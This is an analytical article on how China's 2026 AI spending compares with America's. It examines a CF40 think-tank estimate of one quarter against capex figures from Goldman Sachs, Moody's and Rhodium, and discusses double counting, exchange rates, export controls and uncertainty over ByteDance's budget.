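# How China's AI Spending Compares with America's: The Estimate of One Quarter and the Evidence Around It

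## What counts as AI spending

China will spend about $220 billion on artificial intelligence in 2026, roughly a quarter of the United States' $840 billion or so, according to an estimate released in November 2026 by a research team affiliated with the China Finance 40 Forum (CF40), a Chinese think tank.

The team offered the estimate as a correction to the usual comparison, which sets the capital spending of large technology companies in the two countries side by side. On that measure, the team found China at about one-eighth of the American level, according to The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest*. Both ratios describe the same year but differ in what the team counted.

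"AI spending" has no agreed definition, and the totals given for it vary widely. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* lists four that circulated in 2025: $37 billion for American businesses' spending on generative AI, $100–135 billion for the disclosed sales of AI vendors worldwide, $307 billion for "AI solutions", and $1.478 trillion for all AI spending in the world. Official statistics do not settle the matter. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) points out that national accounts include AI in broader categories such as computer equipment and software, and that the biggest companies combine AI with their other business in their published accounts.

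### The basic terms

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on assets that last for years, such as data centres, servers and chips. Operating expenditure covers running costs, such as rented computing, electricity and salaries, which the company records as expenses in the year they arise. A firm that builds its own data centre therefore reports high capex, while a firm that rents identical machines reports almost none and has high operating expenditure instead.

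AI companies use computation for training, which produces a model, and for inference, which is running the finished model each time someone uses it. They rarely disclose how much they spend on each, but the accounts of Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, give some indication. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, including only $2.38 billion on serving paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The article estimates that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Anthropic runs all its computing as one shared pool and does not disclose how it divides the spending, so the split between training and inference is partly guesswork.

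Most of this work runs on AI accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI models. An accelerator has thousands of small processing units that multiply large tables of numbers in parallel, so it does this far faster than an ordinary processor. Nvidia, an American company, is the leading designer, and Google designs its own. Huawei makes the best-known Chinese accelerators. A survey of 60 executives reported by Fortune (2026) found that many Chinese businesses are also evaluating chips from two smaller domestic makers, Hygon and Cambricon.

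Hyperscalers, which run very large data centres for their own services and for cloud customers, buy the most accelerators. Three of them (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) hold about 65% of the world's cloud market, and none publishes a formal split between AI and ordinary cloud business. The AI share of a hyperscaler's capex therefore has to be estimated, even though the total is a firm number.

US export controls limit sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The limits on chip-making equipment date back to 2018, according to RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), and Japan and the Netherlands have tightened their own rules. Washington first barred advanced AI chips in 2022 and has since changed which chips the ban covers. In December 2025 it allowed approved Chinese buyers to purchase the H200, an Nvidia chip one generation behind the best, at a 25% duty, but kept newer designs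 barred, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. The controls also left a gap around renting. Earlier rules covered shipping chips to companies headquartered in China, but it was less clear whether those companies could rent the same chips in a third country's data centre, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A November 2026 rule now requires a licence for chips bound for any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*.

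These rules affect the spending figures directly, because companies can't buy chips that sellers aren't allowed to sell them. *Examining China's AI Financing*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, found that Tencent's capex drifted down in 2025 because the company had trouble obtaining AI chips. A low Chinese figure may reflect a shortage of chips as well as a shortage of money, and Rhodium's analysts think both play a part.

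### One dollar, from investor to chip

Suppose an investor pays one dollar for shares in an AI lab, a company that trains advanced models. The lab uses the dollar to rent computing power from a cloud company, which spends it on servers. Accelerators make up most of the servers' cost. Different statistics record the dollar at different steps.

Compilers of venture data count money when the investor hands it over. They usually call the total "private AI investment", and a common source is the AI Index, an annual collection of statistics from Stanford University. Lee cites a twentyfold American lead from the index in *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026), an economic modelling paper that uses the same source, notes that such data leave out listed companies, government money and whatever firms spend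 internally on research or infrastructure.

The rent is an operating expense for the lab and revenue for the cloud company, so a total of vendors' sales counts the dollar at this stage. National accountants classify the rent by its use. If the lab rents the machines to train a model and books the cost as research, the rent counts as investment. If a car manufacturer rents them to run its production line, the rent counts as an input to making cars and does not appear directly in gross domestic product (GDP).

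When the cloud company buys the servers, it records the dollar as capital expenditure (capex), the figure most comparisons of China and America use. The chip designer then records its part of the dollar as revenue, so the same money is recorded a fourth time.

The purchase and the rent are each recorded correctly, but adding them together can greatly overstate AI spending. Carpinelli and colleagues priced a rack of 72 Nvidia accelerators at about $4.5 million, including its share of land, building and cooling. Cloud companies list rents of $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year for an equivalent rack. An analyst who added the purchase to one year's rent would report at least $11 million of AI spending on equipment worth $4.5 million. National accountants do count both where the rent pays for research, since GDP measures production and the machine and its services are separate products. But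 a measure of how much money a country is putting into AI shouldn't count both in full, because much of the rent repays the purchase. This overlap may also affect the CF40 estimate of $220 billion, which adds capital expenditure to the cost of training and inference.

In practice, money often flows back to the company that invested it. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon through 2036, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*. Google is also both an investor in Anthropic and a supplier to it. In 2025, 47% of Anthropic's sales came through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, which kept about 16 cents of each dollar, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

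*One Dollar, Three Income Statements*, from the finance newsletter theboringfinanceguy, describes a longer loop. Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI owes the cloud company Oracle more than $300 billion for computing, and Oracle is spending tens of billions on Nvidia chips to supply it. Money that Nvidia invests can therefore return to it as revenue. The newsletter objects only that the companies' figures are not independent of one another. It does not call this fraud, since real chips change hands at every step. The market research firm IDC (2026) describes a similar loop around Microsoft, which has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI and is also its main cloud supplier.

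Capex can also leave out AI spending. Microsoft has committed more than $37 billion to renting capacity from smaller cloud firms, by the newsletter's count, and none of that is capex for Microsoft. In the second quarter of 2026, Tencent made about 51 billion yuan of AI-related prepayments, which it booked under operating cash flow. Rhodium found the sum similar in scale to Tencent's capex for the quarter.

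Some AI spending doesn't come from outside investors. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, develops its own models and plans to fund much of its building from the roughly $50 billion of profit it earned in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance said to weigh spending as much as $89 billion* (the headline is in Singapore dollars; the American figure is $70 billion). Venture data exclude that money but include the billions that OpenAI and Anthropic raise before renting computing from others, so they understate spending in a country whose AI is mostly developed inside large, profitable companies. A sound comparison therefore measures both countries at the same point in the chain. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) similarly warns against comparing venture capital, company capex and public research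 money as if they were one category.

### The main buyers

In America, five companies do most of the buying. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, the parent of Google, run the three largest clouds. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, builds data centres on a comparable scale but mainly for its own services. Oracle is a smaller cloud company with very large AI contracts. Amazon alone expects capex of $220 billion in 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns*. That equals the CF40 team's figure for the whole of China, although Amazon's chief executive said only that most of it would go to AI.

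The Chinese group is more mixed. Alibaba and Tencent are internet conglomerates with large cloud businesses, and Baidu began as a search engine. All three develop their own models. ByteDance, which runs Doubao, China's most popular chatbot, is not listed on a stock exchange, and the public learns of its spending plans from unnamed insiders. Huawei sells cloud computing and makes accelerators. The three state telecom carriers, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, also build data centres. The government budget, state-dominated banks and state-backed venture funds support these companies, and China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* counts them among the main sources of finance.

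Analysts include different numbers of companies in these groups. The Straits Times compares four American hyperscalers with their Chinese rivals, Rhodium follows the cash flow of five, and Caixin Global (2026) reported that the rating agency Moody's counts six. Adding companies to one side changes the ratio even if no company spends more.

### Yuan and dollars

Chinese companies report in yuan, and analysts convert the figures at market exchange rates, which change over time. In February 2025 Alibaba pledged 380 billion yuan over three years for AI and cloud infrastructure. Jon Peddie Research gives this as $52 billion, which implies about 7.3 yuan to the dollar. Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers* gives $57 billion, almost a tenth more, which implies about 6.7.

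The choice of exchange rate makes little difference to the overall comparison. If the CF40 team converted at about 6.7, its $220 billion would be about $202 billion at the older rate, and China's spending would fall from 26% to 24% of America's.

How much a dollar buys is harder to establish. Data centres cost much less to build in China, so ByteDance may be able to match an American rival's capacity for far less money, according to The Straits Times. Ke Yan, an analyst at DZT Research, told the paper that the spending gap is narrower than in the headline figures after adjusting for local costs. But construction is only part of the expense. Server hardware made up about two-thirds of the cost of the rack that Carpinelli and colleagues priced, and a Chinese buyer of Nvidia's H200 also faces the 25% duty. Chip prices have risen too. In the first seven months of 2026, the value of China's chip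 imports rose 58% from a year earlier while the volume rose only about 8%, according to BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), a review from the Bank of Finland's research institute. The mix of chips may also have changed, but higher prices probably account for a good part of the extra spending.

### The measures side by side

The table lists the main kinds of measure. Its figure for computing power comes from a Bulgarian news article, Dir.bg's *Китай изостава в надпреварата за изкуствен интелект*.

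| Measure | China relative to the United States | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All AI spending, 2026 (CF40 team) | about 1/4 | The Korea Times |
| Capex of major technology firms, 2026 (CF40 team) | about 1/8 | The Korea Times |
| Capex of leading technology firms, 2026 (Moody's) | about 1/6 | Caixin Global |
| AI infrastructure investment, 2026 | 15–20% | Rhodium Group |
| Companies' data-centre investment, 2025 | about 1/10 | BOFIT |
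| Private AI investment | 1/20 to 1/23 | Lee; Dir.bg |
| Computing power available to companies | about 1/8 | Dir.bg |
| Percentage points that AI investment adds to GDP growth, 2026 | under 1/3 | The Korea Times |
| Performance of leading models, March 2026 | 2.7% behind | Lee |

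## The China Finance 40 Forum estimate

CF40 works mainly on economic and financial policy, publishing a macroeconomic report each quarter and a longer study each year. Guo Kai heads its research institute. Zhang Bin, a senior researcher, is also a deputy director at the state-run Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and the forum's academic adviser, Huang Yiping, is dean of the National School of Development at Peking University, according to Chang (2026), in *CF40二季度报告出炉*.

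The forum's economists were arguing for a wider view of AI investment months before the estimate appeared. In July 2026 Guo found it puzzling that second-quarter real growth had slowed to 4.3% while growth before adjusting for prices had risen to 5.9%, and that supply and demand were moving in different directions. Guo thought only AI could explain this. Foreign spending on AI was lifting Chinese exports, and China's technology companies and telecom operators were investing heavily in ways that official fixed-asset investment statistics did not fully capture. The forum's annual study, presented in Shanghai on 20 October, predicted that AI would do more to drive manufacturing investment, according to People's Daily Online's *CF40報告書「ニューエコノミーとAIが中国の投資を駆動する主要因に」* (2026).

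The estimate came out on Sunday 1 November. The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper whose article The Korea Times carried, attributed it only to a research team affiliated with the forum. Guo made a similar argument in July, but that doesn't establish that he was on the team. The forum launched its third-quarter macroeconomic report the next day. *CF40报告：中国四季度广义财政支出有望提速* (Wu, 2026), which covers the launch, deals with public spending and doesn't mention the AI figures. The estimate and the quarterly report were probably separate pieces of work.

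The team accepted that China invests much less in AI than America. It also found that AI adds far more to economic growth in the United States than in China, which makes it unlikely that the team only wanted to make China look good.

### The argument over short dramas

The estimate appeared during a public argument in China about whether the country was wasting its AI. The argument concerned the use of tokens, the small units of text, sound or image that a model processes and that companies charge for. According to two figures that spread online in October, 55% of China's tokens were used for short dramas and other video, while 58% of America's were used for programming, research and business automation. Some people concluded that China was repeating the mistake of using gunpowder for fireworks.

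People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, replied on 20 October with a commentary on WeChat, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *官媒：中国AI发展未跑偏 无需崇洋媚外*. The newspaper questioned the source of the figures and pointed out that video inherently uses a great many tokens. It also argued that token use gives some indication of what the market consumes but does not fully measure the resources a country puts into AI. It ended by calling for confidence and patience. The financial news service etnet reported the commentary again on 30 October, two days before the CF40 team released its estimate, in *人民日報：警惕「中國AI跑偏論」，中國AI前景光明* (2026).

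The state-run Global Times had good reason to doubt the figures. Its editorial *Are AI-generated short dramas a waste of computing power?* traced the 55% to the investor records of a listed company that has itself invested heavily in such dramas, and found no authoritative source for the American 58%. ByteDance's Doubao team put video models at about 10% of the company's computing. The columnist Tao still used the 55% and 58% figures in *中美AI發展的路徑不同* to contrast America's focus on research with China's focus on selling applications.

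The CF40 team made a similar complaint about a different statistic, which was that people were using a popular number to represent something larger than it measured. The timing is not evidence that the team was responding to the newspaper's call, and whether its arithmetic is correct does not depend on that.

### From one-eighth to one-quarter

The newspaper account splits China's $220 billion into $160 billion of capex and $60 billion for training and inference. It does not list the companies included in that total or in the American total of $840 billion, and it does not give the exchange rate. It also does not explain how the team separated AI from companies' other investment or arrived at the $60 billion.

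If China's major technology firms spend one-eighth of $840 billion, their capex is $105 billion. That number is an inference, because the account gives no dollar amount for this group, and it holds only if the team took its one-eighth from the same American total. "About one-eighth" could also mean anything from roughly $99 billion to $112 billion. Still, $105 billion is plausible. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent 208 billion yuan, or about $31 billion, in the first half of the year, according to World Journal's *中衝刺AI基建 今年資本支出倍增至9320億 仍比不上美國*. At that pace they would spend about $62 billion over the year, leaving about $43 billion for ByteDance and the other large firms.

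| What the Chinese figure includes | China ($bn) | Share of $840bn | America spends | Gap ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capex of major technology firms | about 105 (inferred) | 12.5% | 8 times as much | 735 |
| AI capex of all firms | 160 | 19.0% | 5.3 times as much | 680 |
| All firms' capex plus training and inference | 220 | 26.2% | 3.8 times as much | 620 |

Including all firms adds $55 billion and raises the ratio by 6.5 percentage points. Including training and inference adds another $60 billion and 7.1 points. With only one of these changes, the ratio is about one-fifth.

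The correction looks larger as a ratio than in dollars. The ratio more than doubles between the first row and the last, but the dollar gap falls by only about a sixth, from $735 billion to $620 billion. The dollar gap matters more for comparing how many data centres each country can build.

### Who spends the extra $55 billion

The move from major technology firms to all firms is the easier of the two to defend, because much of China's building takes place outside the internet companies. Tao describes strong interest in data centres among telecom operators and investment companies owned by local governments, and says Chinese banks are more willing than American banks to lend for such projects. Guo thought the official statistics were missing the telecom operators' spending.

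Leasing spreads the purchases further. In a finance lease, a leasing company buys the equipment and the user pays for it in instalments. Huxiu's *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账，发现了一些有意思的洞见……* (2026), an article about Rhodium's study, reports that 54.3% of Chinese computing projects involve such leases. Depending on the contract, the servers may never appear in the reported capex of the company that uses them. A total for all firms can include them if it covers the leasing companies and counts each server only once.

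Public money may widen the group of builders again. At the forum's event on 2 November, Zhang suggested using part of an 800-billion-yuan state financing programme for computing networks, because such projects might also attract private investors. About 700 billion yuan remained to be paid out in the last quarter, so the programme probably adds little to the total for 2026.

The estimate is weakest in how it separates AI spending from other spending. A telecom operator's data centre also holds ordinary servers for non-AI customers, and a broader definition of "AI-related" would raise the $160 billion figure. The CF40 figure is about 16% higher than Rhodium's estimate of $138.5 billion for China's AI infrastructure this year. The two estimates are close, given that the teams worked separately and the companies do not report AI spending as such.

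### The case for counting training and inference

The $60 billion is more contentious, but there is good reason to want a figure of this kind, because capex leaves out the computing that AI companies rent. Servers rented from a Chinese cloud company still appear in that company's accounts, but those rented from a foreign company with a data centre in Malaysia, for example, do not appear in any Chinese company's capex. The rent is then the only record of the spending on the Chinese side.

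Equipment that the supplier bought in earlier years appears in this year's figures only as rent. Companies also spend money on things other than equipment, namely electricity, data, and the wages of the people who train and run a model. A count limited to capex leaves out both the rent and these other costs, however many companies it includes.

Caixin Global's *America Risks an AI Bubble While China Risks Falling Behind* (2026) points out that an AI model needs substantial computing for each query, whereas earlier internet platforms could add users at almost no extra cost. Someone has to pay for that computing even when the user doesn't. China's daily token consumption rose from about 100 billion at the start of 2024 to 140 trillion in March 2026, according to Huxiu's account of official figures.

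Sales are a poor guide to that cost in China because companies give so much away. Doubao has more than 200 million daily users but earns less than 1 million yuan a day, mostly from shopping commissions. Annualized revenue from all Chinese models is about $10.7 billion. If the team's estimate of $60 billion is right, training and running the models costs between five and six times what customers pay for them.

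So the team was right to look for running costs. The trouble comes from adding them to capex.

### Counting the same server twice

Suppose a cloud company buys servers for $100 million and rents them to an AI lab for $40 million a year. Of that rent, $30 million goes towards the price of the servers and the cloud company's profit, and $10 million pays for electricity, maintenance and staff.

In the first year the cloud company reports $100 million of capex, and the lab reports $40 million of training costs. Adding these gives $140 million, but the country has put only $110 million of resources into AI, in the form of servers and the power and labour needed to run them. The other $30 million is the lab repaying the cloud company for servers already counted. Over four years the sum reaches $260 million, of which $120 million is overlap.

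The same thing can happen inside a single company. ByteDance pays no rent when it trains a model on its own servers, but accountants would normally include depreciation in the cost of training. Depreciation is the part of the servers' purchase price charged to each year of their use. If the team added that training cost to ByteDance's capex, it counted part of the servers' price twice.

In practice, the overlap is spread over several years. Much of the computing in 2026 runs on servers bought in 2025 or earlier, and rent for those servers does not duplicate 2026 capex. But it does mean that some of the spending counted in the 2026 total took place a year or two earlier, when the servers were bought. This effect is smaller when investment is growing fast, as it is in China, where Rhodium expects AI infrastructure capex to rise 103% this year.

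How much of the $60 billion overlaps in this way depends on which companies incur it. Four of the best-known independent labs (Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot) raised about 179 billion yuan in the first eight months of 2026, according to World Journal. Even if they spent all of it, roughly $27 billion, on computing, they would account for less than half of the $60 billion. Much of the rest probably belongs to ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies with large data centres of their own, for which the risk of counting a server twice is greatest.

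If three-quarters of the $60 billion repays hardware, as in the example, only $15 billion is additional to the $160 billion spent on equipment and buildings. China's total then falls to $175 billion, and the ratio to 20.8%. If none of it repays hardware, because the team counted only electricity, wages and similar expenses, the ratio stays at 26.2%. But $60 billion would be a lot to spend on those expenses alone compared with $160 billion on equipment and buildings, so some overlap is likely.

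### What the American $840 billion covers

A fair comparison would count the same kinds of spending for both countries. The Chinese total includes training and inference, but it is unclear from the newspaper account whether the American total also includes both.

If the $840 billion includes running costs, the estimate of one quarter compares like with like, apart from the overlap. America's capex must then be lower than $840 billion, and the inferred $105 billion for China's major firms would fall with it. If the $840 billion is capex alone, the team added running costs only to the Chinese side, and the true ratio is 220/(840 + *x*), where *x* is America's training and inference costs.

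The $840 billion is probably all or mostly capex. Rhodium puts American data-centre investment in 2026 at about $800 billion. If that is roughly right, a total of $840 billion leaves only about $40 billion for running costs, which looks too little for a country with several of the world's largest AI labs.

No single figure for *x* exists, but a few numbers suggest its size. Tom's Hardware reported from Anthropic's filing that the company's computing costs were $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, which comes to about $18 billion a year at the same pace for that one lab. Revenue is a much higher stand-in. OpenAI's sales are running at about $40 billion a year and Anthropic's at $65 billion, according to Huxiu, for a total of $105 billion. Revenue differs from cost, and Anthropic's computing bill in the first half was running well below its current sales. But the $105 billion also excludes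 the models that Google and Meta train and run themselves.

Another way to estimate *x* is to apply China's ratio of running costs to capex. The CF40 team put Chinese running costs at $60 billion and capex at $160 billion, a ratio of 37.5%. The same ratio in America would make *x* $315 billion.

The table shows the ratio for each of these values, first with all running costs included and then with three-quarters of them excluded for both countries, because that share repays hardware in the example.

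| American running costs missing from the $840bn | *x* ($bn) | China's share, all running costs | China's share, overlap removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 26.2% | 20.8% |
| Anthropic's computing costs | 18 | 25.6% | 20.7% |
| Equal to the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | 105 | 23.3% | 20.2% |
| Same proportion of capex as in China | 315 | 19.0% | 19.0% |

The last row returns to 19%, the ratio for capex alone, because adding the same proportion to both countries' capex leaves the ratio unchanged. Counting running costs therefore narrows the gap only if China spends more on them per dollar of capex than America does.

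Chinese labs sell about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that Americans make heavier use of the models they pay for. But American companies may be building well ahead of demand. Peng Wensheng, writing in Caixin's *AI投资热* (2026), saw a danger that America would over-invest and its bubble would burst, while China would under-invest and decline technically. If Peng is right about America, many of its new data centres are not yet heavily used, its running costs are low relative to its capex, and the CF40 team's estimate of one-quarter is more accurate. The evidence about sales makes a ratio of about one-fifth seem more likely.

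The American figure may also cover a narrower set of companies than the Chinese one. When the team estimated AI's effect on growth, it compared investment by major American cloud providers with investment by all Chinese companies. If the $840 billion also covers only the major providers, it leaves out smaller American cloud firms, from which Microsoft alone has agreed to rent more than $37 billion of capacity. If those firms and other American buyers added another $100 billion, Chinese capex would be 17% of American capex rather than 19%.

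However, the estimate may somewhat understate China's share. Amazon's and Microsoft's capex includes data centres all over the world, while the newspaper account describes the Chinese total as domestic. If "domestic" means inside China's borders, the total leaves out whatever ByteDance and Alibaba build or rent abroad.

None of these corrections brings the ratio back down to one-eighth. With the full $220 billion on the Chinese side, that would require $920 billion in American running costs missing from the estimate, more than the entire American total of $840 billion. With only capex counted on both sides, it would require $440 billion of investment by other American companies that the $840 billion leaves out.

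## Company accounts: how much the large firms invest

The CF40 team estimates that China's large technology firms have one-eighth the capital expenditure of America's. Capital expenditure is the best-documented part of AI spending, since listed companies report it every quarter and the largest American ones also forecast it for the year. Even so, the other main estimates for 2026 put China at between under 10% and about 18% of the American level.

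The table compares these counts with the CF40 team's own. Lee reports the forecast by Capital Group, an American investment manager. The Goldman Sachs figures come from a note that Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, published in June. The Economist's comparison appears in Hindustan Times' *How China gets better bang for its buck than America in AI* (2026), and its American total comes from the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence.

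| Forecaster | Date (2026) | Chinese firms | China ($bn) | American firms | US ($bn) | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, in Wallstreetcn | June | Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu | 100 | Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle | over 750 | 13% |
| The Economist, in Hindustan Times | August | Large technology firms | under 74 (implied) | Large technology firms | over 740 | under 10% |
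| Moody's, in Caixin Global | August–September | Leading technology firms | 140 | Six largest hyperscalers | over 785 | 18% |
| Capital Group, in Lee | Month not given | Major technology firms | 118 | Major technology firms | 791 | 15% |
| Rhodium Group | September | 13 surveyed firms, apparently plus ByteDance | 139 | All data-centre investment | about 800 | 17% |
| CF40 team, in The Korea Times | November | All companies, AI capex only | 160 | Not listed | 840 | 19% |

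Moody's expects Chinese capex of $140–165 billion a year in both 2026 and 2027. The table uses the bottom of that range because it best matches Moody's statement that the American firms will spend roughly six times as much. The top of the range would put Chinese capex at 21% of the American firms'.

### Third-quarter results

All the outside forecasts with a known month came before the third-quarter results, which changed the outlook for American spending little. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counted more than $210 billion of capex at Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta between July and September, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies now expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, compared with the $720–745 billion they expected in July. Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion, while Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered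 capacity late. The four spent about $515 billion in the first nine months, so they need to spend another $205–225 billion in the last quarter to meet their forecasts.

Tencent's capital spending reached 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, more than the roughly 79 billion it spent in all of 2025 (The Business Times, *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand*, 2026). It had spent 13 billion in the third quarter of 2025 (Tencent's results announcement). Alibaba's capital spending rose 60% from a year earlier to 50.5 billion yuan (The Straits Times, *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*).

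Tencent and Alibaba together spent about $19.7 billion in the quarter, or 9% of what the four American companies spent. That share was up from about 6% a year earlier, but the gap in dollars also grew, from about $107 billion to $190 billion. Tencent's difficulty in getting chips in 2025 made that year's share unusually low.

A single quarter is a poor guide to annual spending. Alibaba's capex was a quarter lower than in the previous three months. The company's reasons for the 60% increase from a year earlier included the timing of its purchases, faster expansion, more expensive chip components and more demand for ordinary processors to run AI agents, according to 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026). Part of the increase therefore paid for higher prices.

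Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent 208 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. If Alibaba and Tencent spend as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, and Baidu keeps spending the 11.4 billion yuan a quarter that it spent in the second, their total for the year would be about 495 billion yuan, or $74 billion. Doubling the first-half figure gives $62 billion.

Even without ByteDance, that total equals a tenth of The Economist's American figure. "Less than a tenth" now looks too low for total capex, though it may still hold if the Chinese forecast covers only data centres, which is how the article describes it.

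### The month of the forecast

Forecasts for both countries have risen so quickly that any comparison of estimates made half a year apart has to allow for their dates. In late 2025 Goldman Sachs expected China's leading internet companies to invest more than $70 billion in AI in 2026, or 15–20% of the American hyperscalers' spending, which implies an American total of roughly $350–470 billion. By June 2026 the bank's figures were $100 billion for the Chinese companies and more than $750 billion for the American ones.

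Goldman raised its Chinese forecast by about 40%, but China's share fell to 13% because the American forecast rose much faster. The two notes may not cover exactly the same spending, since the earlier one refers to AI-related investment and the later one to total capex. But the four largest American companies have also raised their own guidance by about $90 billion since January, when they expected to spend a little over $640 billion.

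Since June the Chinese figures have risen faster. Comparing a Chinese forecast from September with the American guidance from January would give a ratio of about 22%, and doing the reverse could easily give 10%.

### ByteDance

Sources disagree most about ByteDance, which publishes no accounts. Reports of its planned spending differ by more than a factor of two. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) describes it as the largest spender in China, ahead of Alibaba and Tencent.

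In May, Feng's *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (2026) reported that ByteDance had raised its budget and was giving a larger share of it to Chinese chips. The Financial Times put the AI infrastructure budget at about 200 billion yuan ($29.4 billion), according to Exame's *Na China sem ChatGPT e Claude* (2026), which added that some projections reached $70 billion. Bloomberg had reported $70 billion in June as the upper limit of a plan under discussion, according to The Straits Times' *ByteDance seeks almost $26 billion in its largest offshore loan* (2026). In September the company was still only "considering" that amount, which would be more than double its 2025 spending, according to The Straits Times' *ByteDance gets $37.6b loan, Asia’s second-largest in 2026* (2026).

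The next table divides several Chinese totals by the same American figure, Rhodium's $800 billion. It uses the $74 billion calculated above for Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu.

| Chinese firms counted | China ($bn) | Share of $800bn |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu | 74 | 9% |
| These three plus ByteDance at $29bn | 103 | 13% |
| These three plus ByteDance at $70bn | 144 | 18% |
| Rhodium's wider list | 139 | 17% |

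Leaving ByteDance out makes China look much further behind, and the choice between its two reported budgets changes the comparison as much as adding the entire telecom industry. Subtracting the other three firms from Goldman's $100 billion leaves $26–38 billion for ByteDance, so the bank probably used a figure near the lower budget. The CF40 team's figure of one-eighth also fits the lower budget, because it implies $105 billion for the major firms, almost the same as the second row of the table.

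ByteDance will probably spend less than $70 billion, because that figure is an upper limit it had not committed to as of September and chips are hard to get. But these four firms would still reach 15% of the American total if ByteDance spent only about $50 billion.

### Rhodium's list

Rhodium surveyed a much wider group than Goldman. Its 13 companies are the hyperscalers Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu; Huawei and the three state telecom carriers; the AI labs Zhipu and MiniMax; and four companies that build and rent out data centres (GDS, VNET, RangeIDC and Aofei). Rhodium expects AI infrastructure capex to reach 932 billion yuan this year. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) still used that total in late November, after Tencent and Alibaba had published their third-quarter results.

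ByteDance isn't among the 13 companies, but Rhodium describes ByteDance's larger capex plan as the biggest single contributor to this year's increase. That makes sense only if the 932 billion yuan includes ByteDance's spending. Rhodium most likely studied the finances of 13 companies and added ByteDance to the spending forecast.

Rhodium probably did not add the full $70 billion for ByteDance. That is about 469 billion yuan, which together with the 495 billion for Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu would exceed Rhodium's total even without Huawei or the telecom carriers. Rhodium must have used a lower figure for ByteDance, left out the non-AI part of the big companies' capital spending, or expected Tencent to spend less than it since has. If ByteDance does spend close to $70 billion, Rhodium's total is too low.

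Rhodium's list includes more Chinese companies than Goldman's four, and its Chinese total is $39 billion higher, with a ratio of 17% rather than 13%. Not all of the increase comes from the extra companies, because Rhodium made its forecast three months later, when expectations were higher. But Rhodium counted only AI infrastructure, which excludes some spending in Goldman's total.

The CF40 team's capex-only ratio of 19% is close to Rhodium's 17%, but their Chinese totals differ by more than the ratios suggest. The team counted $21 billion more in China and $40 billion more in America. Using Rhodium's American total would raise the team's ratio to 20%, while using the team's American total would lower Rhodium's to 16.5%. The additional Chinese spending may come from companies that Rhodium did not survey, such as unlisted data-centre owners and the labs DeepSeek and Moonshot.

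A count that includes more Chinese companies should be compared with one that includes more American companies, but most American tallies stop at four to six. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports that five American firms spent $230.4 billion in their latest quarter, which suggests that Oracle spends a little over $20 billion a quarter. SpaceX, which builds the Colossus data centres in Tennessee, plans to invest $88.1 billion this year, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Adding Oracle and SpaceX to the four largest firms gives about $900 billion, though SpaceX also spends on rockets and satellites. Rhodium's Chinese figure is 15% of that total, and the CF40 team's is 18%.

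### Total capex and AI capex

Goldman, Moody's and Capital Group counted companies' total capex, while Rhodium and the CF40 team tried to isolate spending on AI. The difference between the two measures is largest at Amazon, which had capex of $78.7 billion in the third quarter, including $51.1 billion for its cloud business. The remaining $27.6 billion went to other parts of the company, such as warehouses and delivery, and exceeded the combined capex of Tencent and Alibaba.

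Both American and Chinese capex include spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Tencent's definition covers land, office campuses and intellectual property as well as computers and data centres. Counting only AI capex would probably raise China's share of a four- or five-company total by a point or two, because Amazon's warehouses are so expensive. It would barely change Rhodium's ratio, which already compares AI infrastructure with data centres.

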